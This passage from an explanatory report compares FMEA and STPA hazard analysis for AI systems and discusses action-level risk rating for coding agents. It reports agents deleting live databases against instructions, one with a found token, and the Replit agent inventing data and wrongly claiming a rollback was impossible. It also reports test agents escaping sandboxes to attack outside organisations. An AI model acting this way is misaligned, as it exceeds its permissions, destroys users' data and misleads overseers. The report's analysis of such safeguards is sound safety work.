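| Not given | The filmmaker cannot enter a prompt because the demo blocks her choice of words |
| Given when unsafe | Her prompts do not produce very interesting images |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | She puts the words in the wrong order for this program |
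| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She gives up after the first few prompts fail |

In STPA, a control action is "unsafe" if it leads to a hazard, so an action that results in dull pictures qualifies here because the researchers counted creativity among the losses. Word order is an odd example of a timing fault, since a badly worded prompt is a wrong prompt. The original table also marks these entries against four hazards, although the text defines only three for this stage. This small slip breaks the chain from action to loss that STPA is supposed to provide.

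The last step is to trace the causes, known as loss scenarios. The analyst considers whether a controller makes a bad decision, has a wrong model of what it controls, or receives missing or wrong feedback, and whether equipment could malfunction. The 2023 paper gives few causes, but *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) identifies them for the same image generator.

Suppose a hospital commissions a film about breastfeeding, and the demo rejects every prompt that contains the word "breast". The immediate cause is a filter that screens prompts for adult content. In the researchers' diagram of the demo, a "responsible ML" (machine learning) team sets the filter's threshold, while a product team adjusts the image model. In one of their scenarios, the responsible ML team leaves an old threshold in place that may have suited a different use. The team may lack the time or technical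 knowledge to change it, or it may be unclear whose job that is. In another scenario, from the data stage, the product team never properly explains who will use the product, so the responsible ML team falls back on generic guidelines.

An analyst can turn each cause into a safety requirement. For example, the company could require the responsible ML team to test the threshold before launch on prompts from the demo's expected users.

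### Forty-seven entries on each list

The two methods produced lists of similar length at each stage, and the totals were identical.

| Stage | Starting point for FMEA | Failure modes | Starting point for STPA | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | Six filtering steps | 22 | Four control actions | 22 |
| Combining models in a demo | Three functions | 14 | Six control actions | 16 |
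| Use by a filmmaker | Three of seven working steps | 11 | Three control actions | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | | 47 |

The tie is a coincidence and is weak evidence of which method is better. Neither list was meant to be complete, and an analyst can lengthen either one by splitting an entry in two. The same person led both analyses, so she could have carried ideas from one to the other. The researchers compared their findings with published concerns about image generators, but had no record of incidents at a real company to check them against.

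Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The generator might then serve artists from those groups badly. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem discussed before. They judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes in the data stage had clear social or ethical implications, so FMEA found more than technical faults.

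Only the STPA covered how the teams dealt with each other, including problems that an engineer could miss even after testing every model in the demo. One entry was that the responsible ML team sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, which could lead to poor-quality, harmful or unrepresentative training data. At the demo stage, the researchers also noticed that the product team never saw the results from the filter that checks finished images.

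Some of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The STPA of the filmmaker's work includes three entries about clients whose requirements are missing, too restrictive or late. The FMEA has no equivalent, but the researchers had simplified it by leaving out the steps in which the filmmaker shares the storyboard and responds to the client's comments. If they had included those steps, they might well have thought of unclear client requirements. Similarly, an FMEA team could add "send filtering requirements" as a step and ask what happens if it is late, whereas in STPA that question comes up as soon as both teams are on the diagram.

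### Different units for the same failure

FMEA examines a step or function, and STPA examines a control action together with its feedback. The blocked prompt appears in both analyses and shows how they differ in practice. In the FMEA, the failure is that the demo rejects acceptable prompts because the filter removes combinations of words that merely tend to occur with harmful content. The entry has a risk priority number of 245 (7 × 5 × 7), and its safeguard is that the product team monitors user feedback.

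According to the STPA diagram, however, the responsible ML team controls the filter. The filmmaker's complaint would therefore go to people who cannot change the threshold and would have to forward the complaint to that team. The detection score of 7 is poor, but the FMEA entry does not show that the complaint might go to the wrong team. The crash in Tempe involved a similar gap between the software and the operator.

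FMEA was more useful for deciding what to fix first, because it produced a ranking and STPA did not. FMEA multiplies scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A complete failure to filter sensitive data scored 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, while a filter that let some of it through scored 9 × 7 × 5 = 315. The complete failure was more severe, but the analyst expected it to be rarer and easier to notice. These scores were estimates not based on test results, but a manager could at least question them.

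The FMEA was also more detailed in places. It covered six data filters separately, including one for captions that consist mostly of numbers, whereas the STPA diagram combined all automated filtering in one box. It listed the risk that the demo might take too long to produce an image, while none of the unsafe control actions printed for that stage concerns speed. STPA is therefore not a finer version of FMEA, since an analyst using it may treat a whole program as one box in order to examine how two teams manage it.

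FMEA can be coarse too. The 2025 review of risk modelling by Touzet and colleagues has an FMEA row that reads "Deceptive alignment occurs". Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves as its developers want during training but pursues a different goal afterwards. A row this broad could apply to a hiring assistant or a coding agent, and an engineer could not tell from it which step to change. A regulator's category for a whole use, such as recruitment, would be more specific about who might be harmed.

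### PHASE, a version of STPA for AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon turned this work into a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It keeps the four steps of STPA but broadens the losses to include harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. It also adds a type of cause in which existing safeguards no longer fit because a company has retrained or updated a model, or people have found new uses for it. This type of cause matters less for a machine with fixed abilities.

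PHASE recommends that an analyst start small, normally by listing four to six losses and two to six hazards, then drawing a simple diagram with about four or five control actions. She can add detail as she learns more about the system.

The researchers also applied STPA to two medical systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. It was running in the background, with doctors not yet using its warnings. The researchers drew two diagrams of how a hospital might use it. The alarm is feedback in the diagram where doctors can ignore it, but a control action in the one where the hospital requires them to use it, which puts the program above the doctor. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction when it considered how strongly lenders relied on SCHUFA's credit scores.

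An auditor who examined only the sepsis model could find its accuracy acceptable and still miss a serious hazard. A doctor might trust a wrong prediction, or receive so many false alarms that she starts to ignore them. PHASE helps an analyst trace a misdiagnosis to its source, which could be a gap in the training data, a fault in the model or a doctor who misunderstood the alert. If several of these contributed, replacing the model would solve only part of the problem.

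The other medical system, under development in Canada, would decide how much insulin a pump gives a person with diabetes. Rismani and colleagues analysed the pump in operation and identified 17 unsafe control actions, all concerning functional faults such as a wrong dose or a faulty glucose reading. They found no direct social or ethical risk there, but they did find one when they analysed how developers design the model. Training that leaves out under-represented patients could produce the wrong doses for them. A company that examined only the working pump would probably attribute those doses to a technical fault.

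The evidence that other people can use PHASE comes from teaching. Students on a graduate course tried an early version, and the researchers presented it at workshops, including one at Stanford. They do not report any company using it, so we don't know how well it would work for a product team with a launch deadline.

In their earlier interviews with practitioners, Rismani and colleagues spent about five minutes explaining each method, STPA and FMEA, and ten minutes discussing it. Many practitioners already knew processes like FMEA, but STPA seemed to need more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager said that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". These were first impressions from people who had not carried out either analysis.

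### The work involved, and drafts by language models

A common objection to STPA is that it takes too much work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, because each action can go wrong in four ways. With four types of cause for each, the analyst may have to write 320 loss scenarios.

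Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook, disagree. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report their view that STPA needs less time and fewer resources than older methods and reveals more causes. Leveson and Thomas have an obvious interest in the method. In the image generator study, STPA took about as long as FMEA, which is mildly encouraging. But the researchers considered only 13 control actions across the three stages, and the hours may not include much work on causes, where the numbers grow fastest.

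Language models could do some of the writing. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and lists of losses and hazards. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

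The second result is hard to accept. The researchers had included hazards from other systems in the lists, and the model linked 22 of its loss scenarios to them. One of these is "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The reviewers still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Without them, the total falls to 27 of 50, close to the success rate of about half that the paper cites from an earlier study. The experiment also did not measure how many hazards the model missed, and an engineer may never notice these, though she can delete an irrelevant scenario in seconds.

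The model was more helpful at checking links between hazards and losses. In a radiation therapy example, it linked the hazard of exposing a non-patient to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient", a link the handbook had left out. It also suggested other links missing from the handbook's example, but the researchers agreed with only some of them.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways language models fail at this work. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The software around it may keep no record of which prompt produced which result.

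Their tool relies less on the model. Ordinary code creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and fault, and the model must either describe an unsafe case or justify writing "not applicable". The tool then checks the draft for unverified standards and vague words such as "adequate" and "timely". If errors remain, it blocks the PDF and email versions until an engineer corrects them or records a reason for overriding the block. The researchers also ran STPA on the tool itself and found hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

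The blank entries stop a model from skipping a fault, but they cannot make it thorough. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer list may contain repetition, so we can't tell from these numbers which analysis was better. But a company that wanted fewer problems to deal with could choose the model that writes the shortest list and still have every entry filled in.

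In another test, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. When they gave the model 21 rules for conducting STPA, the share it handled fully safely rose from 10 to 80 per cent. This is good evidence that specific instructions help, especially since general principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The test does not show that the hazards in the finished analyses were correct.

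DeepSeek-V3, another of the models, cut off its answers in eight entries, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log records the cut-offs, but an engineer who reads only the finished analysis could conclude that the model had considered those actions and found them harmless. A label such as "not analysed" would be safer.

### No probabilities

An analyst using STPA does not estimate how likely each hazard is, so a team with 47 unsafe control actions needs another way to decide where to start. PHASE recommends setting priorities when writing safety requirements, but does not explain how to write them.

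Supporters of STPA can reply that likelihood scores for a new AI system are often guesses. One research scientist in the interviews said of future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". This is a fair point about a product nobody has used yet, but it is less convincing once a company has logs and could count how often the filter rejects an acceptable prompt. A sensible compromise would be to use STPA to find the problem and then measure its frequency where possible.

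STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it also cannot replace a scheme like the EU AI Act's, which must determine whether a system is high-risk. It cannot settle whether a use is acceptable at all, either. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. FMEA or STPA might make the software slightly safer, but neither would resolve the objection to automating that judgement. A law that rates whole uses can address the objection by banning the use.

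### Who draws the diagram

STPA's results depend heavily on the diagram. If the researchers had left the responsible ML team out of it, they would have had no reason to ask whether that team's requirements might arrive late. The blank entries in Tetteh and colleagues' tool do not solve this problem, because the tool creates them only for controllers already in the diagram.

Some relationships do not fit a diagram of commands and feedback. Two teams may make a decision together, or an engineer may keep quiet to avoid annoying a colleague. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that STPA captures such influence poorly. They recommend that several people with different backgrounds carry out the analysis and compare their lists. This would catch some omissions, but it would add work, and colleagues at the same company may overlook the same things.

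People in the industry asked how either method could work for a general-purpose model, which has no defined application. PHASE proposes choosing something specific that people make with the model, such as a storyboard, and limiting the analysis to how they produce and share it. The analyst must therefore still choose a use before examining the control actions within it, and the analysis will miss any hazard that arises only in another use.

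A company could exploit this freedom. PHASE tells analysts to draw the boundary partly according to what the system's designers can control. In the benefits office, the vendor could reasonably say that it does not control how case handlers work and leave them out of the diagram. The analysis would then cover the program that reads the payslip, but not whether anybody checks its figure of €1,410 against the original. An authority reviewing the diagram could at least see that the handler was missing, an omission that is harder to notice in a list of software faults.

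## Software agents: low-risk uses with destructive steps

An AI agent uses a language model to plan work and carries it out with tools that can, for example, run commands, edit files or send messages. Many agents write software. Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list coding help as a high-risk use, so the provider of an agent that builds websites or customer databases normally has no duty under Article 9 to look for ways it could cause harm. In July 2025, one such agent deleted a company's live database.

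### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes the code. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and Fortune (2025) adds that a "code and action freeze" was in force. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

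The freeze, whatever it consisted of, did not remove the agent's ability to delete data. Replit also used a single database for testing and live customer data, as SaaStr explains in its own account. A command that would have done little harm to a test copy therefore reached the real records.

The agent then made recovery harder. Lemkin said the agent had invented reports and user data, according to SFist (2025). It also told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts on his blog. Replit had already documented that a rollback would reverse database changes, according to The Stack. The deletion was therefore reversible, but Lemkin nearly relied on the agent's claim that it was not.

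Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, NDTV reports. Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent confined to the development database by default. Replit also planned a mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. These measures limit the damage a wrong command can do, but they don't make the model less likely to issue one.

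The agent's changes can still reach the live data in one way, when the user publishes the app. According to Replit's documentation, publishing applies any changes in the structure of the development database, including deleted columns and tables, to the live one. If the agent deletes a column of phone numbers from the development database on Monday and the user publishes on Friday, the customers' numbers will presumably disappear too. The destructive step would then be publishing, even though it sounds routine.

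### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

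The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. Railway's system accepted the agent's request without requiring confirmation.

The backups had apparently gone too, and the most recent one Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

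Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that it keeps separate disaster backups and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. A token for managing domains could destroy a business's records, and he and Crane explain this differently. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the website did not make the choice obvious.

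Whether the same deletion could be undone depended on how somebody requested it. Railway gave people who used its website 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour period to requests from programs.

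Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's account of itself is weak evidence of why it acted. The failure of the rules is more informative. PocketOS had written instructions against destructive commands into the project, and they did not stop the agent, just as Lemkin's had not.

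TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to links that redirect one folder to another, so a command can reach files far from the folder it names. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software, and calculating a failure rate from its count would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

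### Rating each action

A scheme that rates whole uses would have treated Lemkin's app and PocketOS's software as low-risk. Rating the task would not have helped PocketOS either, since work in a test environment sounds safer than work on a live system. Action-level rating sorts each tool call by whether someone can undo it, how much it can affect and whether it involves sensitive data. The rating determines whether the agent may act alone or needs a person's approval first.

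Singapore's government published guidance along these lines in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

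IMDA starts with the use. An organisation considers how severe a failure would be, which depends on the field of work, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether someone could reverse its changes. The organisation then considers how likely a failure is, which rises with more steps, more freedom to choose them, and exposure to untrusted websites. It uses both assessments to decide whether the job suits an agent.

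At the next stage, IMDA recommends that a person approve individual actions that are high-stakes and those that are irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its area of work. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price.

The PocketOS deletion would have required approval on at least two of these grounds, but only if something had recognised the command before it ran. IMDA therefore prefers fixed controls to written instructions. An organisation following its advice would withhold delete access from an agent that doesn't need it, rather than tell the agent not to delete data.

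In one of the framework's worked examples, Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with later audits of a sample |
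| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

The boundary between the tiers depends partly on wording. Granting an access request usually means modifying someone's permissions, so the same change might belong in Tier 1 or Tier 3. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each request is, so if it misreads a request, it could presumably put it in the wrong tier.

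Dayos describes every Tier 1 action as reversible, but reversing an action does not always undo its consequences. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back the next day, but the impostor may already have copied the salary files.

### What the PocketOS agent would have needed permission for

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, comes closer to rating single actions. According to IMDA, by default it may read files but needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact websites. Applying these defaults to the PocketOS case gives a mixed result.

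| Step | CodeBuddy's default treatment |
|---|---|
| Read an unrelated file and find the token | No approval, because the agent only reads |
| Send the deletion request by running a command | Approval, which the user may already have given permanently for the project or command |
| Delete the volume on Railway's servers | Outside CodeBuddy's control |

The scheme would have allowed the first step, although that step gave the agent the power to do everything that followed. Reading a file is reversible and changes nothing, but reading a password or token can make a limited agent very powerful.

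The second step shows how hard it is to rate commands by type. The PocketOS agent sent its request with curl, a common program for contacting web servers. IMDA's example of a routine command that a developer might approve in advance also uses curl, to fetch documentation. CodeBuddy can require new approval when a later command looks suspicious, which would help if it distinguished between these two uses of curl. Tencent's case study does not report how often it detects such differences.

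CodeBuddy also lets users choose looser settings for lower-risk projects, such as prototypes with no credentials for live systems. PocketOS might easily have classed its staging work as lower-risk, because nobody there knew what the token could do.

The organisation that deploys the agent rates the risk, and it has a reason to rate it too low, since each approval takes staff time. But it also has more to lose than the vendor of the hypothetical benefits software, because underrating the risk can lead to the loss of its own database. The car rental firms that depended on PocketOS had no say in the rating.

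Approval works only if people read the requests. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they answer, because few rejections may mean that reviewers approve everything. Few rejections could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A company could find out which is true by planting some dangerous requests, as the radiotherapy researchers did with faulty treatment plans.

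### FMEA for planning and action

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) proposes extending failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to agents, covering the causes of bad actions as well as the actions themselves. For each failure mode, a table lists typical causes, signs that could reveal it and controls that could prevent or limit it.

Pan and colleagues attribute "unsafe actions" to ambiguous procedures, excess permissions, a mistaken target and the lack of a way to undo the action. The last three were present at PocketOS, but the paper appears to cite Abdelwahab's account of the deletion there, so the match does not show that the method could have predicted it. The paper also lists access to credentials as a warning sign. That would have drawn attention to the agent reading the token, but CodeBuddy's distinction between reading and editing would have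 missed it.

The table also covers failures in planning, such as a plan that rests on an invented premise or omits a constraint. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) attributed 55.8 per cent of the problems in its tests of coding agents to planning, mostly because the agents overlooked or misunderstood requirements. Only 5.6 per cent arose because the model could not solve a technical problem. Agents have improved since then, and these problems were mainly incomplete programs rather than destructive actions such as deleting a database.

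A reviewer could approve a sound plan and still get a bad command, because an agent's actions can contradict its own reasoning. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes a category for this failure. An investigator who examines only the last few steps may also miss an early bad decision because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains, it may have no visible effect until many steps later.

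Pan and colleagues' table has no numerical scores, so a manager cannot use it to rank failures as a hospital would. They suggest estimating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but warn that most violations are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 violations cost €10 each and one costs €1 million. The average is about €1,010, although no single violation costs close to that, and a company that had seen only a few hundred of them would probably estimate the average at €10.

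### Misses and false alarms

There is little evidence yet on how well such ratings work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by scope, reversibility, detectability and the agent's autonomy, but describes its ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but not how many requests ended up in the wrong tier.

Pan and colleagues say a proper test would need to measure, among other things, how many severe actions get through, how burdensome false alarms are, how long it takes to contain a failure, and what share of unsafe actions is stopped before having any outside effect.

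An invented example shows why false alarms matter so much. A company's agents make 20,000 tool calls a day, two of which would destroy something important. An automatic gate stops 95 per cent of the destructive calls and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and sends them to a reviewer. On an average day, the reviewer receives about 200 harmless calls and two destructive ones, and the gate misses a destructive call about once every ten days.

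About 99 per cent of the gate's alarms are false, even though it flags only 1 per cent of harmless steps. A reviewer who has correctly approved the last 150 requests may well approve the next one without reading it. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave her with 20 false alarms a day, and might prevent more damage than raising the gate's detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent.

### How small risks accumulate

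Even a very reliable agent can become risky over a long project. Suppose a project takes 200 steps, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one serious error is then 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. Over 1,000 steps it rises to 63 per cent. To keep the risk of the 200-step project at 1 per cent, the company would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

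Anyone rating a single step would reasonably call it low-risk. The calculation assumes that every step could do serious damage, but most steps in a coding project only read files or make changes that a developer can undo. If only five of the 200 steps could cause serious harm, the risk falls to about 0.5 per cent. This is a good argument for action-level rating, which lets a company identify the five steps to guard, provided it doesn't overlook one such as reading the token.

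The result also changes when errors share a cause. Suppose one project in 50 contains a trap, such as a live database with a name that suggests a test copy. Each step in those projects has a 5 per cent chance of a serious error, and steps in the other projects have no risk. The average is still 0.1 per cent per step, but only about 2 per cent of projects now suffer an error, because the errors all occur in the projects with a trap, at an average of ten each.

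An error can also cause others. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure, which leads to an order at a later step that is far too large or too small. These further errors do not change the 18 per cent chance of at least one error, but they can make the first one much more expensive.

A check that stops 90 per cent of serious errors before they do harm reduces the risk over 200 steps from 18 per cent to about 2 per cent. A second, equally good check would reduce it to 0.2 per cent, but only if it catches 90 per cent of the errors that the first one missed. Two checkers built on the same model may miss the same errors, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Pan and colleagues cite research in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that failures are independent.

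Being able to recover data mostly makes errors less severe. Lemkin and PocketOS both got their data back, so neither case would count as a permanent loss, but the rental firms still had customers at the counter and no bookings. A 48-hour period for undoing a deletion helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. People notice a missing database immediately, but they might not notice for months that an agent had deleted the records of a few former customers.

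Rating steps alone can also miss a harmful project whose steps each look harmless. The European Commission's draft guidelines, however, assess linked agents as a whole when they serve a listed high-risk use.

### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, agents at two AI companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

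The Commission's AI Office has asked both companies for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, says the office made the request after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

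The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing them. The Commission has officially said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The investigations would concern the companies' duties as AI developers, so they would not depend on whether anyone had used the agents for a listed high-risk purpose.

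Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents at all. On one reading, the companies' duties had not yet begun, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

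The exemption makes sense for a test that stays inside a sealed environment, because regulators want companies to discover dangerous behaviour before they release a model. It is harder to defend once an agent breaks into a company that never agreed to take part. For Hugging Face, the breach was the same whether OpenAI called the work research or a product. A broad exemption would also give developers a reason to describe risky work as testing for as long as possible. However, both companies disclosed these incidents themselves, and the threat of a fine might make the next company less open.

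Action-level rating is difficult in tests like these. When a test measures how well an agent can hack, the agent is supposed to probe servers for weaknesses, so a gate that blocked every suspicious command would stop the test. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing the action's target and purpose with what the test authorises. They also recommend letting the agent contact only destinations on an approved list, enforced by a system the agent cannot alter. Such a list should block an attack on Hugging Face however the law classifies the test, unless the agent also finds a way around the list.
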